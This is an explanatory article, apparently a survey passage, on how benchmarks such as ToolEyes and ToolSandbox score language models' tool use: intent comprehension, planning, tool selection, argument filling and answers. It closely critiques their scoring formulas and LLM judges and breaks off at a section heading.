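# Benchmarks for tool use by language models: how they measure intent comprehension, planning, tool selection and answers

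## How a model uses tools and where a benchmark can score it

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. On its own it can only write, so it cannot book a flight or change a database record. Its knowledge also ends with its training data, and it can make mistakes in long calculations. Tool use removes some of these limits. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software runs the requested search, calculation or booking and returns the result to the model as text.

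A benchmark for tool use is a collection of tasks, together with a procedure for scoring each attempt, that measures how well models use tools. *Tool Learning with Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists 33 of them, the oldest from April 2023, and researchers have published many more since. Their scores are hard to compare because using a tool well takes several abilities, and the benchmarks differ in which ones they measure. A model may understand a request but pick the wrong tool, or it may pick the right tool, receive the right data and misreport them.

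### From a request to an answer

In this literature, a tool is an outside program that can run at a model's request. Most tools are APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program use another. Qu and colleagues count each API as one tool, while other researchers group several APIs into a single tool, so a benchmark's tool count means little without its definition of a tool.

A model can only ask for a tool if it has the tool's schema, a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and arguments (inputs). Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, an open standard for connecting models to tools, every tool definition has a unique name, a description in ordinary language and a formal specification of the expected inputs. The software around the model collects these definitions by requesting a server's list of tools. The sample reply in a later version of the standard,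 Model Context Protocol (2026), contains a weather tool named "get_weather".

Qu and colleagues follow one request through the whole process. A user wants to know the value in Chinese yuan of 5 ounces of gold plus 1 million Amazon shares. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, first makes a plan by breaking the request into three sub-questions: the current price of gold per ounce in dollars, the current price of an Amazon share in dollars, and the current exchange rate between the dollar and the yuan. The model added the word "current" to all three, so it has already supplied something that the user left unstated.

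For the gold price, the model then receives three candidate tools: one for metal prices, one for news from the website Medium and one for videos about cryptocurrencies. It picks the metal price tool. One collection in the survey holds 16,464 tools, far too many to describe in a model's input. With collections that large, a separate search component, the retriever, usually draws up a shortlist from which the model chooses.

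The schema of the metals tool lists two required arguments. "Symbols" takes the codes of the metals or currencies to look up, and "base" takes the currency for the price. The model fills in "XAU", the international code for gold, and "USD". The tool's name and these two values make up a tool call, the structured text a model outputs to invoke a tool. Software outside the model has to read the call, run the tool and return the result, so a call with the right content still fails if the software cannot read it.

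The tools return 130 dollars for an Amazon share, 1,919.76 dollars for an ounce of gold (with further decimal places) and 7.24 yuan to the dollar. What remains is arithmetic:

- Gold: 5 × 1,919.76 × 7.24 ≈ 69,495 yuan
- Shares: 1,000,000 × 130 × 7.24 = 941,200,000 yuan
- Total: about 941,269,495 yuan

The quantities 5 and 1 million do not appear in any of the three sub-questions. The model has to carry them from the request to the last step, and if it dropped one at that step, every tool call would still be correct. GPT-4's printed answer is slightly off. It gives 941,269,495.87 yuan, while the returned values, with all their decimals, come to 941,269,495.33. The difference of about half a yuan would not matter to any user, but some scoring methods would penalize it.

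A trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of such an attempt, with its messages, calls, tool results and final answer. The trajectory of the gold request is unusually tidy because Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a separate instruction for each stage and had it plan everything at the start. They call this one-step task solving and chose it because it is easier to demonstrate. In iterative task solving, the model decides each next step after reading the result of the previous call, so it can change its plan if, say, the metals tool returns an error. Planning, choosing and calling then recur throughout the trajectory, and the boundaries between them are much harder to see.

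### Five dimensions or four stages

Researchers have cut this process up in several ways. Two divisions matter most for benchmarks.

The more detailed breakdown comes from *ToolEyes* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 568 tools and 382 user requests. It distinguishes five dimensions, or parts of tool use that a benchmark can score separately. Format alignment is producing output that the surrounding software can read, with the expected keywords and no stray sentences. Intent comprehension is working out what the user wants and adjusting when the user adds or changes something. Behaviour planning, or simply planning, is summing up what the model has learned so far and deciding what to do next. Tool selection is choosing a suitable tool and giving it accurate inputs. Answer organisation is combining the collected information into a timely, relevant and correct reply.

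Qu and colleagues instead use four stages: task planning, tool selection, tool calling and response generation. The two schemes cover nearly the same process but divide it into stages differently.

| ToolEyes dimension | In the gold-and-shares request | Stage in Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intent comprehension | The user wants one current total, in yuan | Task planning |
| Planning | Look up two prices and an exchange rate | Task planning |
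| Tool selection (the tool) | Choose the metals tool over the news tool | Tool selection |
| Tool selection (the arguments) | Fill in "XAU" and "USD" | Tool calling |
| Format alignment | Write the call so that software can read it | Tool calling |
| Answer organisation | Multiply, add and report the total | Response generation |

Two differences cause most of the confusion. The survey treats analysing what the user wants as the first part of task planning, not as a separate stage. Ye and colleagues also count the arguments under tool selection, while Qu and colleagues place them under tool calling. A model that chose the metals tool but requested the price of silver would lose marks for tool selection in Ye and colleagues' scheme and for tool calling in Qu and colleagues'. Calling this step argument filling avoids the ambiguity. There is also no settled place for the decision whether to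 use a tool at all. Qu and colleagues assess it with task planning, although it is just as naturally the first step in tool selection.

Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023) discussed intent in more detail in an earlier paper, *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*. They separated intent understanding, which turns the user's words into a definite task, from tool understanding, which is knowing what each tool does and how to operate it. In their example, a user says "I want to book a flight to Beijing next week", and the model has to infer the goal (a reservation), the destination and the time before it can choose an airline booking system and fill in the details. They also pointed out that many requests are vague, and that a model may need to ask the user what was meant.

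Qin and colleagues wrote the choice of the next action as a probability. In slightly simplified notation, with q for the request, h for everything that has happened so far, Tᵢ for one of the available tools and a for the action:

p(a | h, q) = Σᵢ p(a | Tᵢ, h, q) × p(Tᵢ | h, q)

The first factor is the probability that the model takes action a, including its arguments, given that it has selected tool Tᵢ. The second is the probability that it selects Tᵢ. The formula therefore separates tool selection from argument filling quite cleanly. It has no separate factor for intent, but both factors depend on the request q. This fits the practical difficulty that a model's understanding of a request usually shows only in what it does next.

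More recent papers still divide tool use into different stages. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) restores a separate stage of "task understanding" before planning, execution and response. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, use only planning, selection and execution, and they define planning narrowly as the decision, at each turn, to search for more tools, use one or stop. Qu and colleagues define it as breaking up the request, while Ye and colleagues include the quality of the model's reasoning along the way. Two benchmarks that both report a planning score may therefore measure different things.

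### Four ways to produce a score

Nearly all automatic scoring uses one of four methods, or a mixture of them.

The most direct method is comparison with a reference, which is a stored correct call, plan, end state or answer. For the gold request, the reference might be the metals tool with "XAU" and "USD", or the final total. The comparison can be strict or loose. *EgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with first-person video, counts the calls as correct if they include every call in the reference set, so an unnecessary extra call doesn't lower the score on that measure. References rarely cover every acceptable output. The three lookups in the gold request are independent and can come in any order, several tools may offer the same exchange rate, and a stored total is out of date as soon as the share price moves. Strict matching also rejects harmless differences in form, and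 would fail GPT-4's total over a difference of half a yuan. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a grader that expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". This was one of several faults that had held a model to 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. The model reached 95% after the faults were fixed and the software around it was made less restrictive.

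A benchmark can check a model's output against fixed rules without storing a correct answer. A short program tests whether the output has the required form, the tool exists, all the required arguments are present and the model replied within the permitted number of rounds. These tests take little compute and give the same result every time. They show that a call is well formed, but not that it is correct. If the model wrote "XAG", the code for silver, instead of "XAU", the code for gold, the call would still pass all these rules.

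A state check tests whether a database or a set of files ended in the required condition. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may finish by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. There are two common ways to define the required condition. EgoBench compares the final database with the one that the reference calls would produce. The benchmark behind Cao and Liu's study instead tests a list of statements about the final state, all of which must hold. Neither approach scores the steps the model took, so both can credit unexpected solutions but don't show how the model reached them. A state check also works only when the task changes something. The gold request alters no record, so a state check could score it only if the user had also asked for the total to go into a spreadsheet.

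Benchmarks can use large language model (LLM) judges to score what can't be defined exactly. These models grade another model's output against written criteria. A judge can accept "roughly 941 million yuan" as an answer, or assess whether a plan covers the whole request. It can also be instructed to grade only one ability. In *FinToolSyn* (2026), which deals with financial tools, the judge lists the user's intents, checks which of them the chosen tools cover and looks for redundant choices, but is told not to penalise wrong arguments. Under such criteria, the model that requested the price of silver would still earn full marks for choosing the metals tool. However, Anthropic's engineers note that judges cost more than code, can give different verdicts on the same output and need calibration against human experts, whose own grading is the usual standard but is slow and expensive.

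Benchmarks often combine these methods. ToolEyes computes three of its component scores with fixed rules and uses GPT-4 as a judge for the rest. EgoBench's main measure requires a model both to make the reference calls and to leave the database in the correct final state.

### Requiring an ability and scoring it

The gold request requires every ability in the table above, but a benchmark containing it would not necessarily measure them all. Suppose the benchmark scores only whether the final total is correct. One model interprets "1 million Amazon shares" as shares worth 1 million dollars, which is an error in intent comprehension. Another omits the exchange-rate lookup from its plan and reports dollars as yuan, which is a planning error. A third requests the price of silver instead of gold, which is an error in argument filling. A fourth collects all the right values but adds them up wrongly,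 which is an error in answer organisation. All four models score zero, so the score does not show which ability failed.

A task can require an ability without the benchmark reporting a score for that ability. A whole-task score is a single pass-or-fail result for the complete task, or the average of such results over many tasks. It depends on all the abilities involved but, as Cao and Liu observe of overall success rates, does not isolate the effect of any one of them. To report on planning, a benchmark needs a measurement that responds to planning in particular.

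Many benchmarks don't measure particular abilities separately. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, sorted 64 benchmarks by what they report. It found that 24 give only final results, and 25 add figures such as progress, cost or efficiency without tying them to a particular ability. Only 15 include at least one measure or failure category that is tied to one. The survey covers a wider field than tool calling, so the proportions may differ there, but the pattern is similar. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift from checking individual calls to checking success on complete tasks in interactive settings. For example, it lists multi-step tool use as the challenge in GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and task success as what GAIA scores. If this shift continues,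 tasks will require more abilities at once, and their main scores will distinguish fewer of them.

Scoring one ability has the opposite limitation, because a good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) separates five levels at which an evaluation can measure tool use: which tools the model can see, which ones a retriever ranks highly, which ones run, whether the model acts on what they return, and whether the task succeeds. A retriever may rank the metals tool first, for example, and the model may still ignore it. Benchmark designers can also isolate an ability by supplying everything that comes before it, much as Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a finished sub-question and three candidate tools. A wrong choice at that point is clearly an error of tool selection, but a high score does not show whether the model would have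 worked out for itself that it needed the price of gold.

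## Scoring five dimensions in one evaluation

ToolEyes scores a single trajectory separately on five dimensions, so it is a good case for examining what such scores measure. Ye and colleagues at Fudan University released it in January 2024 and published it a year later at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. Newer models have replaced the ten they tested, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The design is still worth studying because the paper gives the formulas and the judge's full instructions, which let a reader trace how each score arises.

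Earlier automatic benchmarks mostly compared a model's calls with stored correct ones. Ye and colleagues objected that stored calls omit acceptable alternatives and go out of date, and that checking only the chosen tool ignores much of what a model has to do. ToolEyes therefore uses fixed rules and GPT-4's judgement, with no stored correct calls or answers.

### Seven scenarios and 382 requests

The requests fall into seven scenarios, each with its own set of tools. GPT-4, which was also one of the ten models tested, had the highest overall score in all seven.

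| Scenario | Tools | Requests | GPT-4's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 27 | 58 | 80.24% |
| Data understanding | 26 | 49 | 71.58% |
| Real-time search | 75 | 56 | 73.99% |
| Application manipulation | 164 | 45 | 70.33% |
| Personal life | 164 | 70 | 68.06% |
| Information retrieval | 150 | 54 | 65.68% |
| Financial transactions | 96 | 50 | 61.58% |

The scenario counts add up to more than the library's 568 tools, presumably because some tools serve several scenarios. The tools are real and return actual information.

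Ye and colleagues recruited professionals from fields related to each scenario to write all the requests. They showed the writers the documentation for one group of tools at a time and asked them to write down needs that those tools could meet. The requests had to be clear and unambiguous and contain the essential information, but the writers could leave out details that common sense would supply. Some requests need only one call, such as "How should I say 'glass' in Chinese?", while others need several, such as a request for hotels and a flight for a trip from Beijing to Seattle.

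Each model had to use the ReAct format, which alternates between written reasoning and actions. In every round it wrote a "Thought" of at most three sentences, an "Action" naming a tool and an "Action Input" with the arguments, and then received the tool's result. The model gave its final answer by calling a special tool named "finish" and had at most nine rounds to do so. The open-source models, which had no training in this kind of task, also received five worked examples, while the other models received none.

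### The six formulas

Five formulas score the dimensions, and a sixth averages the scores. In slightly simplified notation, N is the number of rounds in which the model tries to call a tool, V is the number of those rounds with correctly formatted output, and i is one of the correctly formatted rounds.

| Score | Formula | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Format alignment | F = V / N | Rules |
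| Intent comprehension | I = one rating between 0 and 1 | GPT-4 |
| Planning | P = validity × integrity | GPT-4 for both |
| Tool selection | T = Σᵢ (realityᵢ × matchᵢ) / V | Rules for reality, GPT-4 for match |
| Answer organisation | A = pass × quality | Rules for pass, GPT-4 for quality |
| Overall | (F + I + P + T + A) / 5 | Average of the five |

GPT-4 rates on a scale from 1 to 10, and dividing its ratings by 10 puts them on the scale of the formulas. Every dimension except format alignment uses these ratings, so four fifths of the overall score depends at least partly on GPT-4.

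Format alignment is also the easiest to compute, because a round passes if it has the required keywords and no stray sentences. A model that formats three of four rounds correctly scores 0.75, whatever the calls contain.

To score intent comprehension, GPT-4 reads the tool documentation, the request and the model's thoughts. It rates how consistently the thoughts address the request and how promptly they adapt when the user adds or changes something. If the user does neither, GPT-4 ignores the second criterion. The sample requests in the paper are all single messages, so the rating must often have depended on the first criterion alone.

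The planning score is the product of two ratings of the model's thoughts, validity and integrity. Validity is higher when each thought summarises the previous step comprehensively, sets out the next one in detail and avoids repetition. Integrity depends on grammar, logical consistency and how quickly the model corrects its own inconsistencies.

The tool selection score combines "reality", a check against the documentation, with "match", a check against the model's reasoning. Reality is 1 if the tool exists, the arguments belong to it and no required argument is missing, and 0 otherwise. For match, GPT-4 rates whether the chosen tool suits the model's stated thought better than the other available tools do. Dividing by V rather than N keeps a badly formatted round from lowering this score as well as the format score.

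Neither check covers the values of the arguments, although Ye and colleagues count accurate inputs as part of tool selection. A call to the metals tool for silver instead of gold would pass the rules, and GPT-4 is instructed to judge only whether the tool fits the thought, not whether it fits the user's request. A model asked for the price of gold could therefore write that it needed the price of silver, choose the metals tool and receive full marks. GPT-4 is also instructed to give a 5 whenever the thought is empty, so a model that always picks the right tool but writes no reasoning can score no more than 0.5 for tool selection.

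For answer organisation, "pass" is 1 if the model answers within nine rounds and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues define "quality" as the relevance of the answer and the accuracy of its information. But the judge instructions for quality in their appendix are identical to those for intent comprehension. They concern the model's thoughts and mention neither the final answer nor its accuracy. This may be a copying error, since Ye and colleagues elsewhere attribute one model's low answer scores to irrelevant replies, but the duplication remains in the revised text of December 2024. If GPT-4 did use these instructions, the scores for intent comprehension and answer organisation largely count the same rating twice.

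### One request about Amazon shares

In one example from the paper, a user asks about Amazon's stock, and the model calls the right tool and answers. But GPT-4 rates the model's written thoughts at only 3 and 5 out of 10 on the two planning criteria, so the planning score is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

To calculate an overall score for the trajectory, suppose it took two rounds, one for the call and one for the answer, and GPT-4 gave fairly generous ratings outside planning. The planning ratings in this table come from the paper, but the other ratings and the number of rounds are invented for illustration.

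| Dimension | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Format alignment | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |
| Intent comprehension | 8 out of 10 | 0.80 |
| Planning | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Tool selection | (1 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.8) / 2 | 0.90 |
| Answer organisation | 1 × 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Overall | 3.65 / 5 | 0.73 |

The trajectory loses 27 points out of 100, 17 of them for planning, even though the user got an answer from the right source.

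The model probably didn't plan badly in the ordinary sense. A request that one lookup can satisfy needs hardly any planning and gives the model little to summarise. The judge's criteria reward comprehensive summaries and detailed next steps, but the model's instructions limit each thought to three sentences. A model that follows them by writing one short sentence may lose marks. Grammar also counts towards the planning score, although a clumsy sentence can express a good plan.

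The planning score depends on more than length, though. The judge is supposed to penalise repetition, so a model that pads its thoughts or keeps trying the same failed step should score lower. In a task with many steps, a good summary of what the model has found so far may also help it decide what to do next. Apart from the calls themselves, the thoughts are the only direct evidence of a plan in the trajectory.

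The study includes two versions of ToolLLaMA-2-7B that start from the same base model, but the second was trained on data with more advanced written reasoning. The second version scored 56.30% overall, compared with 41.61% for the first, and Ye and colleagues report that intent comprehension and planning improved in particular. The second version may have learned to plan better, or it may have learned to write the kind of thoughts that GPT-4 rates highly. A direct test would keep the tool calls and the answer fixed, vary only the length of the thoughts and see whether the ratings changed. Without such a test, it is safer to read the planning score as a rating of how fully and coherently a model writes out its reasoning. Read that way, the score can't be fair to a model whose reasoning is hidden from the evaluator.

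Multiplication lowers the score further. Two ratings of 6 out of 10 give a planning score of 0.36, whereas a single rating of 6 gives an intent comprehension score of 0.60. Tool selection and answer organisation also multiply two numbers, but a rule sets one of them to 0 or 1, so a model that passes the rule keeps its full rating. Only planning multiplies two graded ratings, so its score will tend to be the lowest even when GPT-4 gives the same rating throughout.

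Ye and colleagues cite GPT-4's planning score of 35.70% as evidence for one of the paper's main conclusions, that limited thinking skills were a substantial obstacle to tool use. Because the formula multiplies the two ratings, a model that received about 6 out of 10 on both criteria would get almost exactly that score. GPT-4 averaged about 79% on the other four dimensions, so planning may well have been its weakest area, but much of the gap could come from the formula. In the Amazon example, averaging the two ratings instead of multiplying them would raise planning from 0.15 to 0.40 and the overall score from 0.73 to 0.78.

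### What the ten models scored

The ten models came from three groups: general open-source models, models trained specifically for tool use, and closed models from OpenAI. In the names below, 7B, 13B and 70B are model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model | Group | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 70.31% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Closed | 59.61% |
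| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 | Trained for tool use | 56.30% |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1 | Trained for tool use | 41.61% |
| Text-davinci-003 | Closed | 39.71% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | Open-source | 38.76% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | Open-source | 24.27% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | Open-source | 17.98% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | Open-source | 13.59% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | Open-source | 5.29% |

Specialised training evidently helped a great deal. ToolLLaMA is Meta's LLaMA-2 with further training on 126,000 examples of tool use, and its better version reached 80% of GPT-4's score with only 7 billion parameters. It needed an average of 3.1 rounds per request. GPT-4 needed 2.8, while LLaMA-2-chat-7B needed 7.0 of the nine it was allowed.

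The comparison between groups was not quite even, because only the open-source models saw worked examples. Without examples, Text-davinci-003 finished within a point of Vicuna-1.5-7B, but it came out 15 points ahead when Ye and colleagues gave it the same five examples. That lead is about as large as the difference between the two versions of ToolLLaMA, so the prompt could affect a model's rank as much as a change in its training data.

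Scores also varied with the kind of task. The differences between scenarios were statistically significant for all ten models except Vicuna-1.5-13B. Many models did well at text generation and data understanding and worse at information retrieval and financial transactions. Ye and colleagues think this is because a tool for jokes or translations returns something the model can pass straight to the user, while a financial database returns a lot of irrelevant material from which the model has to extract the answer. This is plausible, and it means an overall score probably depends heavily on the mix of tasks. GPT-4's score, for example, would have been lower if more of the requests had concerned finance.

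### When a formatting error spoils every score

Surprisingly, LLaMA-2-chat-70B, the largest of the open-source models, came last. Its interactions failed completely on 91% of the test data because of how it formatted its output. In one example, a user wants to compare how often people in Canada search for "coffee" and "milk". The model correctly names the Google Trends tool and fills in the search terms and the country, but then adds a polite sentence asking for an answer in the format above, which prevents the software from reading the call.

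Such an error should in principle affect only format alignment, but in practice it stops the whole process. If the software cannot read any call, no tool runs and the model has no data for its answer. V is zero, so there are no valid rounds in which to score tool selection either.

GPT-4 could still have given the surviving written thoughts credit for intent comprehension and planning, but the totals indicate that it gave very little. The overall average was 5.29%, so the 91% of interactions that failed cannot have averaged more than about 5.8%. Their five dimension scores therefore added up to less than 0.3 out of 5 on average. The thought about coffee and milk shows a clear grasp of the request, so scores this low seem to reflect the broken format more than the model's understanding.

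If every interaction that failed on format scored zero, the remaining 9% averaged about 59%, close to GPT-3.5-turbo's overall result. This is an upper limit, since any credit for the failed interactions would lower it. The requests on which the model followed the format may also have been unusually easy. Still, the estimate suggests that 5.29% is a poor measure of how well LLaMA-2-chat-70B could choose tools or organise answers.

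Formatting errors lowered the Vicuna models' scores for tool selection in a less obvious way. These models are versions of LLaMA-2 trained further on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared, and they tended to insert backslashes into the names of tools and arguments. The layout of the call was still correct, so the round could count as valid, but the altered name no longer matched the documentation, and "reality" was then 0. Vicuna-1.5-13B averaged 51.86% on reality, compared with 63.49% for the smaller Vicuna-1.5-7B. The larger model chose tools that matched its thought slightly more often, at 93.14% against 89.32%, but scored lower for tool selection because of how it spelled their names.

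Ye and colleagues concluded from these results that larger models could be worse at using tools. The evidence for a general effect of size is thin, because it comes from five models in two families, and LLaMA-2-chat-13B did better than LLaMA-2-chat-7B. Ye and colleagues think that core abilities grow with size, but so do habits that conflict with the task, such as adding conversational remarks. By this explanation, the low scores came from a poor fit between the models and the required format.

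Whether a benchmark should penalize this so heavily depends on its purpose. A developer connecting a model to existing software needs to know that its calls will fail, so a score near zero is accurate for that purpose. The same score would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the model understands requests, because a slightly more tolerant program could discard the extra sentence. Ye and colleagues recommend designing the format around the habits of the model being used, and suggest starting from models trained on code, which are used to structured output. Format alignment therefore depends partly on the software that reads the calls, and changing that software could change the scores even if the model stayed the same.

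### Checking the judge against people

The revised ToolEyes paper adds an analysis of the quality of GPT-4's ratings, since so much of the result depends on them. Three annotators assessed 200 pairs of trajectories, and GPT-4 agreed with them in more than 83.5% of cases. If each pair allowed only two verdicts, guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so GPT-4's judgements reflected much of what the annotators noticed. Random disagreements would also largely cancel out in an average over 382 requests.

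This agreement supports using GPT-4 to tell better trajectories from worse ones, but it gives less support to any particular score. A judge can rank two trajectories correctly while rating both too harshly, so agreement on pairs cannot show that 35.70% is the right figure for GPT-4's planning. It also cannot show that the criteria capture planning, because if they favour detailed summaries, people and a judge who both follow them will tend to agree anyway. Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to tell apart, and almost anyone could tell a typical GPT-4 trajectory from one by LLaMA-2-chat-70B. With up to 16.5% disagreement, the ranking of models with close scores, such as Text-davinci-003 and Vicuna-1.5-7B, is less secure than GPT-4's lead over the open-source models.

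GPT-4 also judged its own work alongside that of its competitors. Judges may favour text they wrote themselves, a tendency called self-preference. A high rate of agreement with people can't rule this out, because the disagreements might be concentrated in the pairs that include GPT-4's own trajectories. The risk is greatest for intent comprehension and planning, where the judge rates the model's prose and no rule limits the score. Those two scores were also very strongly correlated across models.

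ToolEyes has no stored answers, so GPT-4 has to judge accuracy from the tool documentation, the request and the record of the attempt. It may detect that an answer contradicts a tool result in that record, but it is less likely to detect that the tested model looked up the wrong company's shares if that model described the mistake in its thoughts as though it were correct.

### Cost and later alternatives

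The method is also expensive. Each trajectory needs up to four ratings from GPT-4, plus one for every correctly formatted round. Testing ten models on 382 requests produces 3,820 trajectories, so a full evaluation can require more than 15,000 ratings. Ye and colleagues said this cost limited how many models they could test, and they hoped to collect enough data to develop a dedicated scoring model.

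The revised ToolEyes paper keeps the five dimensions unchanged. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026), which deals with agents that act on images of their surroundings, instead scores tool use through four separate tasks, which cover recognising that a tool is needed, selecting one, using it and combining several. The task on using a tool has two stages, calling it and acting on its result. The evaluation also has correct labels, hidden from the model, whereas ToolEyes uses no stored answers. Because the tasks are separate, a formatting failure in one need not remove the evidence about the others, as it did for LLaMA-2-chat-70B in ToolEyes. However, success on four separate tasks doesn't show that a model can complete a single request from beginning to end, which ToolEyes at least requires it to do.

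## Understanding what the user wants

Suppose a user asks for a reminder next Friday at 5 p.m. and the model sets it for the wrong day. The model may have misunderstood which Friday the user meant, which is a failure of intent comprehension, or it may have understood but miscalculated the date. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) shows a case in which GPT-4 added 6 days and 16 hours to the current time without checking what day of the week it was. That looks more like careless calculation than a misread request, but a benchmark that only compares the final time with a reference would give both errors a score of zero.

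ToolEyes tries to measure how well a model understands the user's intent by examining the model's written thoughts. Most other benchmarks use tasks in which a misunderstanding visibly changes the model's behaviour, such as calling a tool when it should have asked a question.

### Missing, scattered and changed information

These tasks create one of three conditions, and the correct reaction is different in each.

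| Condition | What the model sees | Correct reaction | Usual way of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed information is missing | "Create a reminder", with no text or time | Ask for the missing details | Whether the model asked, or whether the finished reminder is right |
| The meaning is spread over several turns | A question about today's weather in Beijing, and later "How about Shanghai?" | Look up today's weather in Shanghai without asking | Comparison with a reference call |
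| The request changes | The user wants a larger shirt, learns that it is sold out and decides to keep the old one | Drop the exchange | State check against the revised goal |

A model should ask the user for a missing detail only if it can't find the detail itself and has a tool that can do the job. If the user names a friend but gives no phone number, for example, the model should look in the contacts first. *RealControlBench* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: call a suitable tool, clarify when the right tool is there but a required argument is missing, and abstain when there is no suitable tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each task that has a missing or ambiguous detail with a version in which the model should act, so a model can't do well by asking every time.

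It is harder to score whether an agent understood what the user wants when the user doesn't state it. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, tracks each hidden intent through the conversation and records whether the agent satisfied it unprompted, learned of it by asking or had to be told. This record is more informative than the final result, which could be the same in all three cases.

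### Required and forbidden events in ToolSandbox

Lu and colleagues at Apple built ToolSandbox around requests people make to a phone assistant. It has 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools, including ones for messages, reminders, settings and weather. About 44% of the tools are stateful, meaning they read, change or depend on stored conditions. For example, the tool for sending a message fails if mobile service is off, and the tool for turning on mobile service fails in low battery mode. The user just asks to send a message, so the model has to discover these obstacles from error messages and work out that the user would want them removed.

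GPT-4o simulates the user. Its instructions contain the user's goal, a "knowledge boundary" that lists what the user does and doesn't know, and a few sample dialogues. The simulated user answers the model's questions and ends the conversation when the task is complete or has clearly failed.

Because a conversation can take many routes, Lu and colleagues score it by events instead of a fixed sequence of calls. Milestones are events that must happen. When the user wants to send a message and mobile service is off, there are four:

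1. The settings show mobile service as on.
2. The model searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The model calls the message tool with the correct arguments, after both of these.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

Software rates the similarity of every turn to every milestone from 0 to 1, then matches turns to milestones to get the highest average similarity while respecting the required order. A model that turns on the service and finds the contact but runs out of turns would get about 0.5. Each milestone's similarity is the geometric mean of the similarities of its fields, so sending the right text to the wrong number scores 0 on the fourth milestone.

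Minefields are events that must not happen. If M is the average similarity for the milestones and m the similarity for the minefields, then

score = M if m = 0, and score = 0 otherwise.

A single forbidden event cancels all credit. In one scenario, the model has a tool that calculates the time between two dates but no tool that gives the current time. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool, so it scored zero.

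That scenario belongs to a category called "insufficient information", although it lacks a tool rather than details from the user. The model should recognise that the task is impossible. Requests with missing or ambiguous details fall under "multiple user turns". Each category has 224 scenarios, and their results are very different.

| Model | All scenarios | Single user turn | Multiple user turns | Insufficient information |
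|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 84.2 | 74.7 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.5 | 67.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 81.8 | 66.6 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 63.1 | 37.3 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 20.1 | 7.9 | 76.8 |

Mistral 7B has the highest score for recognising impossible tasks, but mainly because it often failed to call any tools. Lu and colleagues call this a side effect of the scoring. A high score in the last column is a good sign only if the model also does well when the tools are sufficient, and none of these 2024 models did both.

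The score for multiple user turns also depends on more than whether the model asks for clarification. In the message example, no milestone requires a question. The model gets credit for asking only indirectly, because it could hardly guess the text of the message, and it can still lose that credit through a later mistake. Every model also received the instruction "Ask for clarification if a user request is ambiguous", so the results don't show how often a model would have asked without being told.

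Ambiguity can also arise after the conversation has started. In one example, a user asked GPT-4o for a reminder to buy chocolate milk at a particular Whole Foods. The request seemed complete, but the search tool returned several matching locations. GPT-4o took the first one when it needed to ask the user which store they meant.

### Guessing, asking and refusing

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "return the shirt I bought last week". Suppose the order history contains two shirts from last week, one blue and one red, and the user means the blue one, but nothing in the database shows this. The model can pick one, ask the user, or decline to continue.

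The table shows how these reactions score under four methods. Scores for the second method are based on two assumed milestones, looking up the orders and returning the blue shirt, and an assumed minefield, returning the red one. The third method gives credit only if the model asks. The fourth requires both the right outcome and evidence that the model obtained the information it needed.

| Reaction | State check | Milestones and minefield | Asking required | Outcome with evidence |
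|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then returns the blue shirt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks up the orders, then refuses | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With a state check, a model that always guesses would average 0.5 on tasks like this one without detecting the missing detail. With ten shirts it would average 0.1, so guessing inflates scores most when there are few options. Most users would much prefer the refusal to the return of the wrong shirt, but the state check gives both a zero, and only the minefield distinguishes them.

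*EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) tested nine models on versions of 63 office and app tasks with missing, redundant or conflicting information. On the easier tasks, 22.7% of the successful results with imperfect information were "ungrounded", meaning that the output was correct but the model had not obtained all the facts it depended on. Some of these models had guessed what the user wanted and others had skipped a relevant file, so the figure does not measure guesses about intent alone. It does suggest that outcome checks count many lucky results as successes.

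Counting a model's questions is a poor way to measure how well it understands what the user wants. Xu and colleagues take the number of facts a model requests and subtract the number it needs to request. In the shirt example, asking one well-chosen question scores 0, and also asking about two irrelevant details scores +2. Guessing and refusing both score −1, which could be mistaken for efficiency. The average score for failed attempts was negative for all nine models.

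An LLM judge can assess the quality of the model's questions. The rubric in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) ranks clear questions about every withheld detail highest, vague or irrelevant questions lower, and calling tools without asking lowest. The lucky guess would score poorly under this rubric, but the score depends on a judge's reading of the conversation.

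### Tasks that need the user's knowledge

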